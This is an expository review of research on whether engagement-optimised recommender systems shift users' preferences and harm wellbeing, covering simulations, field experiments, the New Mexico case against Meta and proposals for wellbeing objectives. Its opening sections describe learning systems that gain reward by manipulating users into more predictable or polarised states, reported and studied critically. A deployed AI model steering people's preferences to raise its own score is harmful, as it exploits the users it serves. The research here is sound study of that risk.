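Rewarding a recommender only for the next click does not always remove its incentive to change users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when pursuing it would improve the system's performance but the learning method behaves as though it were absent. In this sense, rewarding only the next click hides the incentive to change users without removing it.

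One test of this used a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round, so a program that always cooperates averages half a point more per round than one that always defects. A program trained only on the current round's reward should defect every time, and ordinary training almost always produced a program that did.

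The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now learned to cooperate, even though each still trained only on immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the outer loop kept them.

The same thing happened in a toy news recommender. Showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users became more loyal when they liked the top article. The outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests weak systems could not exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among separate populations, so that none would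 benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

Companies already run something like an outer loop when they keep whichever version of a ranker brings more people back the following week. This favours versions that change people in ways that bring them back, even though no version plans ahead. An A/B test of two or three versions is a far weaker search than population-based training, so the effect is presumably weaker too.

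### Estimating the shift in advance

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers estimate a recommender's influence before they deploy it. A neural network uses ordinary logs of what each user saw and chose to estimate a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, then uses those preferences to predict which item the user will pick from the next set. Nobody observes preferences directly, so the training compares the predicted choice with the actual one.

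To test a new recommender, the designers have it choose a set of items for a simulated user. They then draw the user's choice from the network's prediction, add it to the user's history and repeat. After many runs, they can estimate how preferences would change under a recommender that no real person has used.

Carroll and colleagues then compare the result with two "safe" preference trajectories and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good shift. In the first, the user's initial preferences never change. The second, which they call the natural shift, is the path preferences would take if the user saw randomly chosen items. They measure the distance in engagement, meaning how much value the items this user chose would have had for someone with the safe preferences. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of the items' values under the user's current,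 initial and natural preferences.

In the simulation, users behave less randomly in some regions of preference space than in others, so the recommender can perform better by moving them into those regions. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
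| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one region. The items users ended up choosing had almost no value to them by the preferences they started with. The short-horizon recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to both safe paths. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would accept voluntarily.

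Those figures come from training on the simulated users themselves. When the researchers trained the systems inside the learned model, as a real company would have to, the penalty still raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52 and reduced engagement by about 14%. However, the learned model made the worst system, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender from the table, look safer than it was, scoring it at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the systems in the right order.

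### What the simulations assume

All three simulations were designed so that a recommender could do better by influencing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule for polarisation, Krueger and colleagues made interest rise with exposure, and Carroll and colleagues made some preferences easier to satisfy. The experiments show that if recommendations can move people into states where they click more, systems trained with common learning methods can learn to do so. They don't measure how easily recommendations change real people.

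Most such models also treat users as passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Someone who notices a feed filling up with one subject and starts skipping those items is harder to steer than the users in the earlier simulations.

Language models offer more lifelike simulated users. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 language-model agents browse a service that recommended only action and horror films, then rate 500 randomly selected films. The agents tended to rate the over-represented genres higher, especially after browsing more than 20 pages. This matches the exposure effect that psychologists report in people, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so the result is better evidence that the agents imitate people than that recommendations change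 people.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

Russell's version of the argument does not apply to many deployed recommenders, because they optimize over too short a period. X's main ranking, for example, does not count what the user does next week.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest now uses in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. Part of a recommended item's reward depends on what the user does in the rest of the session, such as saving or downloading other items, with later actions counting for less. The method adds these rewards to ordinary prediction models instead of using full reinforcement learning. According to the paper, full reinforcement learning remains hard to deploy because it needs a lot of interaction data and has to choose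 among an enormous number of items.

To choose the rewards, the engineers studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the following two weeks, a change that about 4% of these users made. So they chose the rewards partly because they were associated with a change in users' habits. People's habits can change without their tastes changing, and some of the best predictors seem benign. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth predicted a lasting return, while skimming a wide range of content predicted the opposite once the engineers allowed for how much each person had seen.

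Another Pinterest system ranks items partly by how likely people are to return to what they save. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. YouTube's gains from reinforcement learning were also small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the published effects on watch time at less than one per cent.

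Given these numbers, current systems are unlikely to have found powerful ways to change their users. If they had, switching to longer horizons should have produced larger gains. But a one per cent change in the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people could still include large changes in a few of them.

A recommender with a short horizon can still reinforce preference shifts. In the two-step example, a system that optimizes only for the next click starts with the neutral item. If the user comes across one extreme item anyway, because a friend shares it or the system tests it, the next extreme item has a 0.9 chance of a click and the neutral one 0.5. The system then picks extreme items every time, reinforcing a shift it did not plan.

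### What field experiments find

The best field evidence of a shift comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

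Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed on it called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Switching also made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Across all the questions on policy and current events, there was a small but clear shift in opinion of 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

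Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them. Gauthier and colleagues found that at the end of the experiment, people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts on the chronological feed than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. These continued follows may partly explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found that turning their algorithms off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

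The experiment shows that a feed can shift opinions, but it gives little support to Russell's explanation of why. If the algorithm earned clicks by pushing people towards extremes, we might expect them to become more partisan or more hostile to the other party, but neither partisanship nor hostility changed significantly. Opinion moved in one direction, and X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts than the chronological feed did. Those posts may have attracted more engagement at the time, in which case the algorithm would have promoted them even if they had persuaded nobody.

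Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four studies with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three studies, participants chose up to five videos from recommendations that either mostly agreed with the last video or were evenly balanced. The fourth assigned people a series of videos whose extremity either increased or stayed constant. The recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. This is evidence against Russell's claim, but the sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, whereas his claim concerns thousands of nudges over months. The results do not rule out long-term effects, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

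There is also doubt about whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards radical videos at all. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of a 2024 study, concluded that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than people typically do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). If so, users' own choices explain more of their radical viewing than the current recommendations do. But earlier recommendations may have shaped those choices, and following the current ones at random can't show whether they did.

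Results also depend on what researchers change in the feed. In another experiment on X, moving posts hostile to the other party up or down changed how people felt about that party. In a comment published by Science Media Centre España, an expert notes that changing the ideological mix often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect, and warns against generalising from short-term effects during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election.

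Users' behaviour can appear to show a shift in their preferences when there has been none. For example, after the digital wellbeing campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, users may have clicked differently because the recommender had corrected its underestimate of an interest they already had, even if the campaign persuaded nobody.

None of these experiments tests for tampering in the second sense, where a system chooses items *because* they change people. A company could get closer by randomly assigning users to a long-horizon or a short-horizon ranker for a year and surveying their opinions before and after. Russell acknowledged on the podcast that the available evidence is suggestive but "not conclusive", and blamed the lack of access to the platforms' data. He also qualified his claim that algorithms had learnt to manipulate people, adding "at least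 according to the mathematical models that we built".

### Which shifts are bad

Even with perfect data, somebody would have to decide which shifts in users' preferences to prevent. People's tastes change all the time, and recommendations often contribute. Few would call it harmful if someone heard one jazz record and spent the next year listening to jazz.

Neither of Carroll and colleagues' baselines handles this case well. Comparing users with their initial preferences penalizes every new interest, so a system optimized strictly for that measure would keep people as they are. Comparing them with users of a random feed allows for change, but nobody uses such a feed outside an experiment. The researchers would have preferred to know how a person's tastes would develop if they could see and absorb everything, but no data on such a person can exist, so they used random items instead.

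*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences relative to a baseline. It treats preference change as natural and focuses mainly on large or rapid shifts that leave the person worse off. The right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. For example, a fifteen-year-old's tastes would change quickly even without a recommender.

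Designers could instead try to remove the incentive to change people, rather than penalise the changes themselves. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this, because it doesn't penalise a system when a good argument changes somebody's mind. One version rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, so changing the real user's preferences earns no reward. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model has to be updated as people change. Otherwise, someone who becomes interested in politics independently will keep getting a feed that assumes they aren't interested.

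Asking users does not settle the matter either. In the two-step example, the user prefers the neutral item at first and the extreme one a step later. The user would therefore call the shift a loss if surveyed beforehand, but might call it a success if surveyed afterwards. A recommender trained on satisfaction surveys could raise its score by changing what satisfies people, just as one trained on clicks could change what they click on. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines are crude, but defend using them by arguing that a recommender without a baseline term already applies no penalty to any preference shift.

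## What experiments show about engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

Someone who watches videos until 1 a.m. may have wanted each one when it came up, regret the evening the next morning, and be no more anxious a month later than if they had gone to bed. Researchers measure stated preference by asking people whether they want to see a particular post, later satisfaction by asking them to look back over a day or a fortnight, and mental health by using symptom questionnaires. Engagement can be a decent guide to one of these outcomes but a poor guide to another.

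### Why people consume more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare social media to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in both cases. In their model, the platform tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

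The model splits each user in two. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2, while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
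- *p* is the probability that an item makes system 1 want another, in which case the user carries on without deciding to. The paper calls this "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v̄* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the user still watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average before system 1 lets go, and loses *W* on each of them. This gives:

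**expected items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)**

**expected value to the user = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)**

If the expected value is negative, system 2 anticipates this and the user doesn't open the app. Suppose *v̄* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
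| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The very moreish feed and the more interesting one both produce sessions of about 14 items, but the first is worth 1 to the user and the second is worth 7. An A/B test on session length can't distinguish them. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish because sessions keep getting longer, the user eventually gains nothing from being there. Making the feed any more moreish then causes the user to leave, which would look baffling in the data because engagement had been rising until then. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts after being among the heaviest users.

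Moreishness is not always bad, because a gripping post may also be a better one. If each item's value in the example rises by 0.4*p*, the user does best at *p* = 0.5, with a value of 6. But sessions continue to lengthen until *p* reaches about 0.9, where the value is back to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide over only part of the range, and the platform can't tell which part.

The result depends on treating what people plan to do as what they really want. Someone who means to watch lectures and watches comedy instead may not have made a mistake. The model may also understate the problem, since it assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. A user who underestimates *p* would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off. The model also leaves out true addiction, in which past use changes how much a person enjoys or needs further use.

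*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, published in April 2026, extends the argument from one user to a whole population. It combines the bias towards fast reactions with two other mechanisms. The first is that behaviour becomes training data, so small early differences grow. The second is that millions of people in the same loop can produce results nobody wanted, such as widespread hostility or envy. The paper offers a framework and no new data, but it discusses an older experiment, MusicLab, that shows the loop. Participants judged songs by unknown artists, listed in order of previous downloads. Songs that got ahead early stayed ahead, different songs won when the experimenters ran identical copies of the chart, and a song's quality did not predict its popularity well. Popularity can therefore be a poor guide to value even without personalisation.

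### What people say they want to see

The most direct comparison between engagement and stated preference comes from a study of Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, how they now felt about each side.

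The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Hostility towards the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | | −0.17 |
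| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The bottom row is the important one. Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but for political tweets its engagement objective conflicted with their stated preferences. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did, so people could stay longer even when shown political tweets they would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms keep whatever brings people back, but readers felt more of every emotion the survey covered, including anger.

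The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of roughly twenty. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and fewer partisan tweets than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side, so asking people what they want may have made it more one-sided. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, instead of at random, reduced hostility without that side effect.

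These results come from a small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find polite posts from the other political side that people do want. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because it had shown people some of the accounts they followed.

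In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 US users of X in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, instead of their views on single posts. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The posts available from accounts a person followed tended to match that person's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted from that pool correlated negatively with the person's own (−0.15). The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

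Replies may explain some of this. Posts that people liked or reposted usually fitted their values. Posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average, perhaps because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a like, and X's August 2026 formula still weighted it ten times as heavily. Someone who argues with a post is therefore likely to get more posts of the same kind. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. Their measure is also less direct than Milli and colleagues' question, because a person can care about nature without wanting a feed full of it.

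### Satisfaction afterwards

A person can approve of each post and still think the hour was wasted, so later satisfaction has to be measured separately. In *For you vs. for everyone*, 88 TikTok users spent a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, used it for less time and felt more in control, but they enjoyed it less. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, personalisation seems to have increased both moreishness and value. Other changes between the two weeks could also have caused these differences, and a week is too short to show whether people would have got used to the less personalised feed.

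Some engaging content seems to add little enjoyment. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of three feeds: one ranked for engagement, one chronological, and one designed to give lower rank to toxic posts and to posts from people who post constantly. The researchers surveyed participants every week and analysed about 20 million posts. The third feed showed people less toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

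The largest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of US adults for up to six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, added news or replaced some political posts. The alternatives were meant to reduce hostility between parties, and they did so slightly. But people with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences over the previous two weeks, by 0.038 standard deviations.

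Most of that decline came from two of the five alternatives, one that added news stories and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The researchers suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The version that promoted constructive posts and pushed down insulting ones caused no significant decline. Time spent did not follow satisfaction either, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rising by 0.32 on X.

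The changes to the feeds did not improve people's experience. Almost any well-intentioned change should have done so if engagement ranking gave people the opposite of what satisfied them. But none of these feeds optimised for satisfaction, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a feed built for that purpose could be.

### Mental health when the feed or the account goes

Researchers can test effects on mental health by changing the feed or by paying people to leave the platform. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiments that paid people to leave, both by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. In the first, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations (SD) higher. In the second, published in 2025, deactivating Facebook before the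 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD. A different type of study used the fact that Facebook opened to US colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by a similar amount, 0.085 SD.

These effects are small. If symptoms follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.09 standard deviations moves at most about 4 in 100 people across any threshold, such as the cutoff for moderate depression. Leaving Facebook also changes many things at once, including exposure to its ranking algorithm, time spent on the site, comparisons with friends and political arguments.

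Experiments that change only the feed have mostly found no effect on wellbeing. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people on X between the chronological and algorithmic feeds for seven weeks, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD, but neither switch significantly affected subjective wellbeing. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing after up to six months. Their study was large enough to detect a change of 0.038 SD in people's experiences, so it would probably have detected a similar average change in wellbeing. But it altered feeds only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

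Moods can respond to a feed faster than lasting symptoms do. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), seeing more or fewer hostile political posts for a week changed how angry and sad people felt. But a week of anger does not necessarily lead to lasting symptoms, and removing the posts that cause it may not relieve them.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments if a classifier predicted that more than a third of human raters would call them toxic. Comparison groups either saw everything or had a similar number of posts hidden at random. The researchers expected the filter to have opposing effects, and the harmful one was larger. Anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group,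 but not when posts were hidden at random. The increase is about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale.

Of the possible causes the study measured, loneliness rose the most, by 0.34 standard deviations. Much of the hidden political content came from the user's own side, and the harm was greater among people whose feeds contained more posts by peers. People who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics rather than friends, were hardly affected. The researchers conclude that unpleasant posts can also provide company, because they show people what their friends are angry about.

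This finding needs replication. The proportion of people with at least moderate symptoms reportedly rose by 12 percentage points, but if everyone's score on a bell curve shifted by 0.15 SD, only about 6 in 100 people would cross a single cutoff. Some of the gap arises because people were counted if they crossed the cutoff on either scale. The rest may be noise, or many people may have been just below the cutoffs. The larger study by Stray and colleagues included a feed that ranked toxic posts lower without hiding them, and found no overall effect on wellbeing. Still, the reported rise in symptoms is a reason not to assume that a feed with nicer posts is better for people.

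### The dispute over young people

Most of these experiments studied adults, but the fiercest argument is about teenagers. Both sides presented their evidence in New Mexico's case against Meta, which the state won. The First Judicial District Court heard that the proportion of young people in the state with major depressive episodes more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. The parties disagreed about how much of the increase was caused by social media.

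Zachary Ward, the state's expert, gave the most specific answer. Of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern, he estimated that 21% would not have had it but for social media. That amounts to about one in ten of all children in the age group. Epidemiologists call the first figure an attributable fraction:

**attributable fraction = (observed rate − rate expected without the cause) / observed rate**

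Ward's two figures imply that about 48 in every 100 children had a concern, and that about 38 would have had one without social media, which is 21% fewer. His estimates for particular conditions ranged from 15% for lost sleep to 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils, with 20% for symptoms of anxiety and 26% for symptoms of depression.

The 48 can come from a survey, but the 38 has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. Ward estimated the effect of social media from the 2023 student survey, adjusted as described earlier, and from published studies, giving priority to those with strong designs. A modest error in the comparison makes a large difference to the answer. A rise from 38 to 48 is an increase in risk of about a quarter. Associations of that size appear in the raw survey data, where students who used social media more than once an hour were 23% more likely than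 the others to report persistent sadness and 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression. But a child who is bullied at school or unhappy at home might both use social media more and be more depressed. Depression may also lead to more scrolling, and a survey that questions each student once can't establish which came first.

Jean Twenge, another expert for the state, testified that depression rose across the population as teenagers spent more time on social media. She also testified that most studies following the same adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments become less lonely and depressed when they cut down. Each type of study has different weaknesses, so agreement between them is more persuasive than any one alone.

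Meta's experts Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's statistics. The judge found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. He called the other three experts' analysis too "restrictive" and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole. The judge also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients, but this has little bearing on whether a study can separate cause from correlation.

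The two sides were partly answering different questions. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, something counts as a cause of harm if it is a significant link in bringing the harm about, even if there are other causes. Evidence can meet that standard and still fall well short of definitive scientific proof. The judge also wrote that, even without the percentages, Meta's methods of optimising for engagement would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep among teenagers, so the ruling does not depend on the 21% being right.

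Outside reviews partly support each side. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory warned that features designed to maximise engagement can encourage excessive use, and a 2026 advisory said screen use is most likely to harm children when it is designed to encourage more use. A report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine listed other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation, and described benefits of social media such as contact with friends. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* accepts that researchers still debate whether social media causes harm, though reviews that pool many studies consistently find an association.

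The experiments provide a rough check on Ward's estimate. On a bell curve, a rise from 38% to 48% corresponds to a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations, three to four times the effect of deactivating Facebook or of its arrival at colleges. This conversion is approximate because Ward's measure counts children with any one of several conditions. Both estimates could be right, since Ward's covers children's use of every platform over years, while the deactivation experiments tested adults during a few weeks without one platform. The experiments make it likely that social media harms some young people's mental health, but they don't confirm an effect as large as Ward's, and the number of young people harmed remains very uncertain.

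### How much of this is ranking

Neither Ward's figures nor the deactivation experiments isolate the effect of recommendation algorithms. A teenager without social media would also be without group chats, public like counts, late-night notifications and messages from strangers. The 2023 advisory lists recommendation algorithms as an engagement feature alongside notifications, autoplay, infinite scroll and visible likes. The 21% also covers other companies' platforms as well as Meta's. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in the judgment, 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook.

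Ranking could still contribute to the harm in at least two ways. The experiment on X found that it keeps people on the app for longer, and some of the harm may come from the time spent there. Ranking also selects what vulnerable people see. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, an interview study, a 19-year-old described pausing on a few videos that matched her low mood, "and then it just spirals". Other participants said that content connected to an old problem kept returning after they had recovered. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, the registered plan for a laboratory experiment, reports that in an earlier field experiment algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity. The planned experiment will compare what people watch in simulated feeds with what they say they want, and measure how they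 feel afterwards.

The null results from the feed experiments don't rule out harm to a small share of users. If an algorithm worsened symptoms by half a standard deviation in 2% of its users and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be 0.01 SD, which none of the experiments described here could have detected. They would also have missed most harm specific to teenagers, since the large ones recruited adults.

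Platforms could run the missing experiment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring them to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and allow independent audits. To settle the question about ranking, a company would have to change the ranking for one group and keep the rest of the app the same. It would also have to include teenagers, with proper consent and safeguards, and measure symptoms as well as clicks. Users who were already struggling would need separate reporting, because an average could hide the effects on them.

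## Putting wellbeing into the objective

A company that wanted its recommender to count wellbeing would have to define wellbeing, find a way to measure it, and use that measure in ranking. Platforms have already done this for narrower problems. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how they did it for clickbait, the lurid headlines that rise when items are ranked by clicks. Designers first tried simple corrections, such as counting how long a reader stayed on a page before coming back. Most large platforms later had people label examples of clickbait, trained models to recognise it, and ranked it lower.

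Stray and colleagues call the three steps identification, operationalisation and adjustment. Designers can make the adjustment by training the ranking model on the new measure, favouring changes that improve it when deciding what to launch, or moving items up and down as the system assembles the feed.

The 2021 paper also criticised companies for fixing one problem at a time, often after it has spread, when the fix can cause a worse one. Optimising for time in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect them and their friends. The paper proposed using established wellbeing questionnaires, involving users in the design, and letting people correct the system as they use it. It also suggested showing users a summary of their past month on the platform and asking how happy they were with it. Judging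 by what companies have published, they have made the most progress on surveying users, though they mostly ask about single posts.

### What wellbeing means

Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want, though many versions count only what they would want if calm and well informed. According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These typically include knowledge, friendship, health and achievement.

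Suppose a user's feed has room for one of three items: a comedy clip, a guitar lesson, or a post from an old friend whose father has just died. The user loves the comedy. She finds guitar practice tedious but badly wants to play by the summer, and she has been avoiding sad news. A designer who counts pleasure would show her the comedy, and one who counts satisfied desires would show her the guitar lesson. A designer working from a list of goods with friendship near the top would show her the friend's post. That designer would also have to choose weights, because the list doesn't include how much friendship counts relative to achievement.

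Proposals for better feeds seldom name a theory of wellbeing, but they tend to lean towards one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposes that platforms optimise for "long-term user value", which it defines by users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This is a desire theory that leaves out impulses. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) doubt that impulses can be filtered out without a prior idea of what is good. Observed choices reflect addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as a person's values, so somebody has to decide which choices to throw out.

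Two other papers are closer to lists. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), which is about chatbots, divides wellbeing into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) compiles values that matter for recommenders in particular, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute counts more than 30 of them.

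The choice of an account of wellbeing matters most when people's considered aims are bad for them. A teenager with anorexia may deliberately seek out diet videos for months. A feed built around her aspirations would supply them, unlike one built around a list of goods that includes health. For minors, the Knight-Georgetown Institute says platforms may also draw on evidence from public health authorities, which in practice means using such a list.

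### Asking people

The most direct measure is an item survey, which asks a user about one post or video. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Facebook and Instagram have both asked whether a post was worth the user's time. A survey can also show why a user liked a post. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

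Users' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Users also give nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube avoided this by using a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

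Periodic surveys ask about a day, a week or life in general. YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day, and Meta has surveyed users to find out what share had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. A wellbeing questionnaire is closer to what the designer wants to know, but it gives very little information about any one recommendation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a large Chinese video platform where a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, so a monthly wellbeing score would have to be divided among about 12,000 videos. Companies therefore use periodic surveys mainly to compare whole versions of a ranking, and use surveys about individual items inside the ranking itself.

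Even item surveys cover only a tiny share of what people see. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those requests (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

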